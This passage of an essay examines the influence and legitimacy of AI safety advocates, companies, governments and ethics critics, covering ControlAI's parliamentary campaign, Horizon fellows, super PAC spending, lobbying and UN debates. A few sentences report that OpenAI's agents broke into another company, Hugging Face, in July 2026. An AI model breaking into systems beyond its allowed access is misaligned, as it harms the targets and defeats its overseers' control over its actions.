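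African researchers have different priorities. Cecil Abungu of ILINA, who wants governments to prepare for extreme risks, is also a co-author of the African agenda, which puts human rights first. His co-authorship suggests that ILINA is not simply passing on a foreign syllabus. Segun and colleagues cite an ILINA critique of the Union's strategy and fault the strategy for offering little on technical safety measures.

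The objection therefore seems right about where the vocabulary and institutions came from, but mostly wrong about what Southern researchers do with them. There is less evidence that these researchers have changed how people in rich countries think. Bissyandé, another author of the African agenda, now sits on the UN panel, and his co-author Stephanie Kasaon contributed to the Singapore Consensus, so their ideas at least have a way to reach people there. But the next edition of the report that Segun and colleagues had treated as the gold standard left out bias and environmental harm, two of the subjects on which they had the most to add.

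## Advocates' access to governments and who holds them to account

The critics' second step holds that AI safety advocates set the world's priorities. Whether they do depends on how far into government they get, because several different things pass for influence:

- *Being heard*: a minister or legislator listens to them.
- *Placing people*: someone they have trained or paid works in an office that makes policy.
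- *Drafting*: they write words that a legislator then proposes as law.
- *Deciding*: they cast the vote or sign the document that makes a rule binding.

A minister can meet an advocate and then disregard what she said. An advocate who drafts a bill has more power, even if the bill fails, because legislators spend the debate arguing about her definitions. But only the people who make the decision can bind those who disagree with it.

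### Being heard

The British government took extreme risks from AI more seriously in 2023 than almost any other government. In April Ian Hogarth, who had invested in several AI companies, published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race towards what he called "God-like AI". In June the government made him chair of a £100 million taskforce, which it turned into the AI Safety Institute in November. That month the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also hosted the Bletchley summit, where governments declared that advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

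Politico reported in September 2023 that people connected with effective altruism had helped turn Sunak's attention to the risk of human extinction from AI. The dates and appointments are on record, but their influence on him is inferred. Sunak had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and he wanted AI companies to come to Britain. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts complained in an open letter that the organisers of the AI Safety Summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

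New Humanist, a British magazine, points out that neither Parliament nor Congress passed a law creating the British institute or its American counterpart. It also reports complaints that the institutes have not explained why they study some risks and not others. The institutes can only make recommendations, and later governments easily redirected them. In 2025 British ministers renamed theirs the AI Security Institute and took bias off its agenda, and the Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the American institute's name. A statute would have given legislators a say in creating the institutes and made them harder to change.

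ControlAI's campaign among British parliamentarians is much better documented. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, about three staff began approaching legislators in December 2024 with no contacts. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 legislators had signed the group's statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took five and a half years to win over 246 legislators. The signatories of ControlAI's statement cite the scientists and company heads who in 2023 called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They say superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ask for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

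lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they let its staff comment on a draft, as they openly declare. Their praise for the campaign's efficiency therefore deserves some caution, but the names are easier to check, because ControlAI displays many of them on its website.

The signatories have not all endorsed the same policy. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, went further in September 2026 and asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, the peer who leads the parliamentary campaign, says that success for her would include "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". Many people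 who fear an AI race would not want another country to join it.

ControlAI has also worked abroad. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), its founder, Andrea Miotti, reports that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026, and says its work led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. The witnesses included Miotti, a ControlAI colleague, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. This comes close to a group filling a committee's witness list with its allies, although Miotti does not claim to have picked the witnesses and names only some of them.

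### Placing people in government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit founded in 2022, trains people with technical backgrounds for government work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes placements of one or two years in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. The advertisement for the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, which appears on an effective altruism website under "Global catastrophic risks", offers placements of six to twelve months. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, was Horizon's first funder. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the institute to donors, states that every fellow who has finished the programme has stayed in policy or public service.

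According to press reports in October 2023, Horizon fellows were involved in negotiations over how Congress would regulate AI. Critics feared that they would turn legislators towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain companies immediately. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called the arrangement "a conflict of interest" because fellows work on policies in which their funder has a stake. Horizon replied that it does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology.

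Stretton's charge does not require proof that any fellow improperly influenced the wording of a bill, because a conflict of interest exists before anyone acts on it. Proof of influence is needed for the stronger claim that fellows steered Congress. It is also hard to say what policy they steered it toward, since Congress has yet to pass a law regulating the most advanced models.

A fellow answers to the senator she works for, who can dismiss her, and voters can remove the senator. But a constituent who calls the office to complain about AI will not usually learn who pays the adviser who answers. Horizon publishes a list of its fellows, though a constituent would have to know to look for it. AI companies have also helped fund fellows. Politico reported in December 2023 that Google and Microsoft were among those helping to pay, through a scientific association, for fellows who worked on AI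 in Senate offices.

### Drafting rules

Advocates have written at least one complete bill. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* describes how the group prepared it with help from parliamentary lawyers, presented it to the prime minister's office and invited legislators to introduce it. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) names ControlAI as the drafter.

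The bill's definition of "superintelligence" departs from the usual meaning. It covers any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, circumvent or render ineffective the relevant human authorities. A hacking system that could shut down every police control room in the country might qualify even if it were poor at other tasks, such as writing an essay. The drafters may have good reasons for judging a system by the harm it can do, but an MP who thinks he is voting on science-fiction machines may be voting on systems much closer to being built.

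ControlAI also advised on a "kill switch" amendment to a cyber security bill, which Sobel put forward on 18 March 2026 with the support of 11 MPs. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Their operators could challenge the order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

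American advocates have done better in the states. In California, an outside group that proposes a bill and works on its text is called its sponsor. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have made the largest developers take precautions against catastrophe. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying by industry groups and companies, including OpenAI. In 2025 Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, which makes those developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The safety groups Encode and the Secure AI Project were among its sponsors. In New York, Hinton and Bengio backed a similar bill by state assembly member Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

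Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the most ambitious proposal in Congress. Their bill would ban superintelligence and halt other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. People who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. A photograph in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) shows Sanders speaking eight days earlier at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation. This is evidence that he and the campaigners associate with each other, but not that they wrote his bill.

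### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, American campaign committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI in the midterm elections. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light federal regulation, while Public First, which started a few months later, wants stricter rules. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

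| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and AI safety advocates | The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |
| Primary contest over Alex Bores | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

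Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost in June, although his side had spent nearly twice as much. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), he told the Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal records shortly before the vote and found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The group did take a risk on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom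 AI super PACs supported also lost. Candidates who win with the group's support may still disagree with its funders. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

Public First helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, to Congress. But Democrats won majorities in both chambers for many reasons, and by election day two thirds of voters thought that AI would do society more harm than good. An exit poll cannot show how many of these voters had data centres in mind rather than extinction. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judge in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters gave lawmakers a mandate to act on AI. If so, the mandate belongs to the lawmakers, who can lose it in two years, not to the groups that paid for campaign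 advertisements.

Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog has made the unproved claim that this broke federal disclosure rules. Public First's funding is awkward in a different way, because part of it came from a company that builds the systems Public First wants to regulate. A voter who saw its advertisements could not easily have told whether they came from safety advocates or from one AI company competing with another.

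### How much access the companies have

AI companies have far more access to ministers than safety advocates do. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings on AI between British ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. That comparison is rather unfair, since it sets more than 50 organisations against a single campaign group that chose to concentrate on backbenchers. The figures for the science and technology department are more telling. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all the charities, universities, unions and others outside the industry had 28 between them.

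In the United States, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Each sum was a company record, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology firm, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. The figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI add up to about $5.8 million, but the Project On Government Oversight puts their combined total at about $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to accounting methods, since Nvidia reports under tax rules and the other two under the lobbying law. The Project On Government Oversight estimates that the three companies have spent about $37 million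 since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026.

Not all of this money went toward opposing safety rules. Nvidia lobbied on 6G networks and Anthropic on children's online safety, and Anthropic supports more regulation than most of its rivals do. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a declared expense cannot show that a company got what it wanted. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, complained that all the money is on the side of no regulation. He is wrong about the elections, where Public First says it spent more than Leading the Future, but closer to the truth about meetings with ministers.

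### Who decides

Governments have turned down most of what AI safety advocates wanted. In Britain, the Burnham government rejected the kill switch and refused to support Sobel's bill. Private members' bills rarely become law without government help (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). In October 2026 the government instead proposed its own clause, which would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). ControlAI's campaign may have helped bring this about, but OpenAI's agents had broken into another company in July, which would have worried ministers even without any briefings.

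In Washington, the Sanders and Casar bills are still in committee. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licences for new models and rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation, though it includes some national security measures, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In September his administration preferred a voluntary accord with the companies. The incoming Democratic majorities may be friendlier, and a new cross-party caucus on AI safety already has more than two dozen members in the House of Representatives. But a federal law needs the approval of both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so it is much easier for a group to block one than to pass one.

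The critics' second step is therefore false if "set priorities" means deciding them, but true in the weaker sense of setting the agenda. Advocates got superintelligence debated in the House of Lords, wrote a bill that British MPs must respond to, and helped write a law that binds companies in California. They owe something to the people whose agenda they change.

### The democratic objection

Someone who accepts all this could still object to how the advocates work. They brief legislators in private, where nobody else can correct a mistake. The public may not know that an adviser or a draft came from a campaign, and people who would lose by a proposal often hear about it only when it is nearly finished. New Humanist argues that laws should be open to debate and challenge, limited in scope and reversible, and warns that people who believe extinction is near may treat these safeguards as luxuries.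 It cites a 2024 paper in *Science* in which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for expert agencies able to "act swiftly", and observes that acting quickly rarely leaves time for public debate.

Advocates reply that elected officials still decide and that supporters of every cause lobby them. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign led to Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, and few people think the campaigners usurped Parliament's authority. If private briefings were illegitimate, most charities, the AI companies and many AI ethics groups would have to close their parliamentary offices.

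The reply has some merit, but the comparison with the Big Ask is imperfect. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs during that campaign, so MPs heard from voters before they signed. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits these with only five to ten of the 125 signatures. Staff obtained nearly all the rest by talking to legislators directly. Almost half of the Westminster signatories sit in the House of Lords, and voters cannot remove them.

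Elected officials also don't listen to everyone equally. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the outcomes of nearly 1,800 American policy questions with what different groups wanted. They concluded in 2014 that average citizens had little independent effect on policy, while wealthy people and business groups had a substantial effect. Other scholars dispute the size of the gap. If Gilens and Page are roughly right, a senator's vote doesn't by itself show that the public had a say, although their result counts against the companies more than against the advocates.

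### Disclosure, consultation and published evidence

Most of these complaints have fairly simple remedies. Disclosure deals with hidden affiliations. British ministers must publish their meetings with outside groups, so anyone could count the industry's 530 meetings. MPs do not have to, so the public knows about ControlAI's briefings mainly because ControlAI chose to report them. Parliament could extend the rule to MPs and peers. A legislator introducing a bill could name on its first page the organisation that wrote it. Congressional offices could list who pays each fellow and keep fellows off bills their funders campaign for.

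*Open consultation* gives people a chance to object before a text is settled. Sobel's bill would restrict superintelligence and its "precursors", which might affect university laboratories, companies that rent out computing power and hospitals that use large models. ControlAI could have published its draft, invited comments from all of them and released its answers before going to the prime minister's office. A twelve-week consultation is short compared with the sixteen months ControlAI spent collecting signatures, although advocates who think superintelligence may be three years away will resent the delay.

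Publishing the evidence presented in private briefings would let outsiders challenge it. If an advocate posts the slides she shows to MPs, a computer scientist who thinks she has exaggerated can write to the same MPs. Safety institutes could also publish their reasons for testing some risks and not others, which would answer one of the main complaints against them. Any disclosure rules should cover companies too, or they would mostly burden advocates, who get fewer meetings.

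None of these remedies would give people abroad a vote. Sobel's bill would have Britain lead a coalition to prohibit superintelligence worldwide, but a consultation in London is unlikely to reach a nurse in Nairobi unless someone seeks her out. An expiry clause would give people who miss the consultation a useful second chance. The European Union's AI Act requires periodic reviews but has no expiry date. If a ban on superintelligence expired after five years, its supporters would have to persuade people who had lived under it to renew it.

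## How companies, governments and AI ethics critics compare as voices for humanity

Ministers and legislators hear from AI safety advocates, AI companies, foreign governments and AI ethics critics, nearly all of whom claim at some point to have humanity's interests at heart. If none of the others has a mandate from humanity either, the advocates' lack of one may not be a special failing. Political scientists who study the European Union have useful terms for comparing such claims. People have little direct control over the EU officials who make rules for them, so the EU's defenders have had to look for justifications other than elections.

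### Consent, results and procedure

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, starts from Abraham Lincoln's phrases "by the people" and "for the people". Government is *by* the people when its binding decisions come from what they actually want. He calls this input legitimacy, and it is roughly consent. Government is *for* the people when its decisions serve their common interest, which he calls output legitimacy. A government must also not use its power to harm minorities or individuals. A dictator who built excellent hospitals would have some output legitimacy but no input legitimacy, and he would lose much of his output legitimacy if his police tortured people.

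Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, the quality of the procedure between what people want and what they get. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge a procedure by its accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. Theorists often let good results make up for missing consent, or consent make up for poor results. For example, people might accept a mayor they never elected if the buses run on time. According to Schmidt and Wood, a good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either consent or results, though a bad one can discredit both.

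Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about people who govern. Scharpf asks what could give someone a duty to obey a decision she dislikes, but nobody has a duty to obey an open letter. The three standards are therefore applied more loosely to advocates and critics, to judge who has agreed to their role, how openly they work and what their work has led to. The scores below are judgements on that basis.

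| Claimant | Consent (input) | Procedure (throughput) | Results (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety advocates | Weak: only members, donors and signatories have agreed | Mixed: public letters, but private briefings | Some: laws in California and New York, but no limit on superintelligence |
| AI companies | Weak: customers choose a product, bystanders choose nothing | Weak but improving: companies pick their own evaluators | Mixed: useful products, and break-ins by their own models |
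| Elected governments | Strong at home, none abroad | Mixed: public lawmaking, but also unexplained orders | Weak so far on the most advanced systems |
| Unelected governments | Weak at home, none abroad | Weak: courts and newspapers can rarely challenge them | Mixed: China has binding rules for chatbots |
| The United Nations | Moderate: nearly every state takes part, but people have no vote | Fairly strong: open applications and published reports | Weak: no power over companies |
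| AI ethics critics | Weak for the public, stronger for groups with members | Mixed: published research, but little formal accountability | Some: more accurate face-analysis software, for example |

### What the companies promise

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to ensure that artificial general intelligence, defined as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". It also declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must put another person's interests before her own, and that person can usually sue her if she fails to, but humanity cannot sue OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce the charitable purposes of the non-profit that controls the company, and OpenAI had to negotiate with both before it restructured in 2025, but they answer only to voters in their own states.

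The charter's promise is about results, but Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, once wanted people's consent as well. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that in other people's place, he would resent a few strangers deciding what happened to him. No such board exists. Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses Altman of lying, but the facts fit an abandoned plan equally well.

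In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies improve their models more slowly so that safety research can keep up. His case for building AI at all also rests on results. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
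2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic, which Amodei runs, committed to the first step without waiting for others. This should improve procedure a good deal, since evaluators could report incidents that a company would rather keep quiet. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for the state, and the bank cannot dismiss them. A company that invites its own evaluators can choose them and later stop inviting them, unless a government makes the arrangement compulsory. Even with excellent evaluators, the company would not have the public's consent.

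Amodei addresses consent in one sentence, writing that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that slower progress would leave time for public debate. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that a democratic process would have to start with whether to build the technology, not how to use it. In September Amodei told CBS that he could accept some kind of joint oversight by elected governments but that it "would be the work of years". The oversight might well come too late, since he has written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027.

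Amodei's explanation is that politics is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. The comparison is fair, but slowing the companies down would partly address the problem, and a company that finds parliaments too slow could also wait for them.

Altman and Amodei appealed to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Amodei told the council that "no company and no nation can manage this alone". Industry leaders differed even there. Clément Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, had been attacked by OpenAI's agents in July, wanted more freely available AI so that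 people could defend themselves (Mint, *AI at UNGA 2026*, 2026). Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, replied that the companies were admitting that preventing disaster could not be left to them (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*, 2026).

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may be sincere, but a company in the lead has more to gain than its rivals from an agreement to slow down.

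### Whether the companies impose risk without consent

Torres asks readers to imagine a fertiliser company in Toronto announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would stop it at once, yet AI companies warn of greater harm from their own product and carry on. Amodei gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive, but Torres reports this as the chance that AI kills everyone. Torres's objection does not depend on the figure, since even a much smaller risk would fall on people who never agreed to it.

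Scharpf cites the Roman law maxim that someone who has consented to a risk cannot complain of the injury. People who subscribe to a chatbot accept some risks, such as bad advice, but an AI catastrophe would also kill people who have never used a chatbot and never agreed to any risk.

The companies could reply that every technology endangers bystanders, and that motorists don't ask pedestrians for a mandate. But pedestrians elect the governments that license drivers, set speed limits and make insurance compulsory, a collective form of consent. Governments have made far fewer rules for the most advanced AI systems. The companies also argue that if one of them stopped, a less careful one would take the lead. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that this race "is not a law of nature" and that the companies had chosen it, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against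 unilateral AI control*. He is right about the companies as a group, but any one of them may still have to choose between continuing and letting a less careful company lead.

Torres complains that the companies never asked people whether they wanted chatbots. Several companies have consulted the public on how chatbots should behave, but in Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell explains why this doesn't amount to consent. When OpenAI paid for experiments in "democratic process", it asked for ideas on questions such as how a chatbot should discuss public figures. It left out who decides when to release a model and who gets the money, and it said that the results would not be binding. Farrell uses Hanna Pitkin's account of representation to argue that a representative sample of citizens can only give information about what the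 public thinks. The public has not authorised the sample, which has usually disbanded before anyone could complain to its members.

Farrell's point applies equally to the citizens' assemblies that some safety advocates might want, so an elected body would still have to adopt an assembly's verdict on superintelligence.

### Governments and the people outside their borders

An elected government has the consent that companies and campaigners lack, and it can make companies obey. But only its own voters have given that consent. Scharpf gives the example of the German central bank in the 1990s, which could trace its authority back to German voters, but whose interest rate decisions also put people in France out of work without French voters' consent.

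American AI policy also affects people outside the United States. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Unlike Americans, Kenyans who think he is wrong cannot vote against his party. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, assured other countries that the United States wants them to share in the benefits, but sharing in the benefits would not give them a say in the policy.

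Most of the world's people do not have a freely elected government to speak for them either. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, estimated that about 72 percent of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024. V-Dem counts India as an autocracy, which raises the figure considerably, but it would still be large without India.

A government with a domestic mandate can still follow a poor procedure. In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released two new models, American officials issued an export control order that led the company to suspend access to them. The officials said that users might get round the models' safeguards against hacking, which Anthropic disputed. As Domino and Weedon point out, the government gave no clear process or standard of evidence, and it eventually lifted the restrictions. A government can make a leading company withdraw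 its models almost overnight, which no advocate can do, and it can do so without explaining how it reached its decision.

Three months later, the White House chose a much gentler method. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary accord under which each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of its board. These are procedural improvements, like Amodei's evaluators. But Congress did not vote on the accord and no court can enforce it, so a company that broke it would risk little beyond embarrassment.

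The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in late September, officials had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. After the meeting, the United States announced a channel for such incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's participation matters because Amodei's plan puts agreement among democracies first. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* attacked the plan as an attempt to keep China out of AI governance.

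The two countries have about a fifth of the world's people. If their talks prevented a catastrophe, everyone would benefit, though the other four fifths would have had no part in the talks. Other countries could perhaps consent afterwards, as many did with the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated that treaty and then opened it to everyone, and more than a hundred states signed within a few months. France and China were free to refuse and did so. A state that refused to join a treaty on superintelligence would still benefit if the treaty worked, but it would also suffer any disaster the treaty failed to prevent.

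### One state, one vote

The United Nations comes closest to representing everyone. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, has called for AI "built by humanity, with humanity, and for all humanity". But in the General Assembly, China, with 1.4 billion people, has the same single vote as Tuvalu, with about ten thousand. Governments cast these votes, including unelected ones. In the Security Council, any one of five countries can veto a binding decision.

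Giving votes to people instead of states would make representation proportional to population, but Scharpf's account suggests this would not be enough. People accept defeat by a majority when they trust it to care about their welfare too, and he thinks this trust depends on a shared identity. Bavarians more or less share one with other Germans. If Indians and Chinese, who are about a third of humanity, tipped a world referendum in favour of building superintelligence, Brazilians might not feel bound by the result. Scharpf also mentions a sense of "common fate" among the conditions for majority rule, and a danger that would kill everybody may be humanity's best basis for one.

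The UN's other weakness is that it has little power over the people who build AI. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, notes that in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, states committed themselves to making their laws comply with human rights but only "called on" technology companies to respect them. Private firms still decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. Chesterman is hardly hostile to the UN, having been the principal researcher for its advisory body on AI. He is reviewing a 600-page book on global AI governance that uses the word "we" more than 400 times, and he complains that the word hides the differences between states, international bodies and companies. Safety advocates also use "we" in a way that hides these differences.

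Even an authorised speaker can easily go beyond their role, as Bengio did at the Security Council. He spoke as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, whose job is to assess evidence, but he also urged governments to adopt binding international rules. On that point he can only have been speaking for himself, though his listeners could easily have missed the change.

### What closeness to affected people adds

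Nobody elected AI ethics critics or digital rights groups either, and some of them have had considerable influence. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), written for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group in Washington, reports that the center proposed an international panel on AI's effects while the UN's advisers were preparing their report, and that this informed their recommendations. Others also called for such a panel, but by the center's own account, a small unelected group helped shape an institution that now advises the world's governments.

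Critics can also end up speaking for everyone. Torres writes of AI, "We don't want it", where "we" means the public. One of the surveys Torres cites found that 53 percent of employees in the United States had a negative view of AI and 43 percent a positive one. That majority is from one country's workforce, and tens of millions of Americans disagree with it.

Many AI ethics critics would say they have a better claim to speak for humanity than safety advocates do, because they work closely with the people AI harms. This argument has some merit. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The worst program misclassified about 35 percent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini, who is Ghanaian-American, took up the subject after face-detection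 software failed to find her face until she put on a white mask. Her experience let her notice a fault the companies had missed. After she and Gebru measured it, anyone could check their figures, and the companies improved their software.

Their finding left campaigners divided over what to do next. Some wanted the software to work equally well on every face. Others wanted to stop the police from using it at all, because more accurate software would also help the police track Black people around a city. Both groups included people whom the software had misjudged, so direct experience of the harm could not show which group was right.

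Working closely with the people a system harms can also mislead. A lawyer who has fought fifty appeals for people whose benefits a welfare algorithm cut off knows far more than a minister about what that does to a family. But she has not met the people the algorithm paid sooner, so she is poorly placed to say whether it does more harm than good.

Being authorised to speak for people counts for more than being close to a harm, and some groups have both advantages. In May 2023 more than 150 workers in Nairobi who had moderated content for technology companies voted to form a union. Its officers can speak for members about pay and trauma with an authority that neither PauseAI nor a professor at Columbia has. They have no special authority on whether the world should deal with moderators' working conditions or extinction first, because that question also concerns people outside the union. No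 group can claim to be closer than others to a danger that would kill everybody.

### If nobody may speak without a mandate

Some critics treat the safety advocates' lack of a mandate as a reason for them to stop. Applied to everyone, their rule leads to a strange place:

1. Nobody may press priorities for AI on the world without a mandate from the world.
2. AI companies, AI ethics critics and digital rights groups have no such mandate, and governments have one only from their own citizens, if at all.
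3. So all of them should stop.

If they all obeyed the rule, the objections would stop but AI development would continue, because a company can train a new model without claiming to speak for humanity. The rule would mostly protect the people already building AI.

An AI ethics critic could answer that other people's lack of a mandate does not give the advocates one. That is true, so the comparison cannot justify the advocates' claims to speak for humanity. It shows only that a critic who keeps campaigning must either drop the demand for a mandate or explain why it doesn't apply to her. She has a reasonable explanation if she speaks about particular people, such as the families cut off by an algorithm, because she then claims much less than someone who speaks about everybody. That explanation fails when she argues that every country's AI policy should put present harms before extinction, because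 she is then setting priorities for the whole world too.

She might also say that the advocates deserve more scrutiny because ministers listen to them more. This better argument concerns influence rather than mandates. By the same reasoning, the companies deserve the most scrutiny, since they meet ministers far more often than either group does.

### Why deciding needs more justification than objecting

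Suppose a company wants to store explosives next to a school. A father can object without a vote of the other parents, even if he is the only one who minds. The company needs permission, because its explosives would endanger children whose parents have not agreed to the risk. The local council, which can give or refuse permission, needs to have won an election and ought to hear both sides. If the father joined the council, he too would need votes, even if his opinion stayed the same.

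Scharpf's account explains this difference by tying the need for legitimacy to the power to make decisions that bind people who disagree. Governments have this power, but safety advocates and AI ethics critics do not. AI companies fall outside his definition, since nobody has a duty to obey OpenAI. But they resemble governments in that people who object to the risk of a catastrophe cannot opt out of it, just as they cannot opt out of a tax.

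Amodei could object that refusing to build is also a choice, one that "deprives humanity of benefits". If the company's explosives were for a mine that supplied metal for medical scanners, the father's objection might lead to deaths. But the council, not the father, would impose that harm if it agreed with him, and it would then owe the patients an explanation.

A government that bans superintelligence has to justify itself to the people who might have lived longer with it, and one that lets companies go ahead, to the people they put at risk. Trump's refusal to slow AI down and Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence in Britain would both decide something for people in other countries. The main difference is that a later government could repeal a ban, though too late for some patients, while no government could reverse an extinction.

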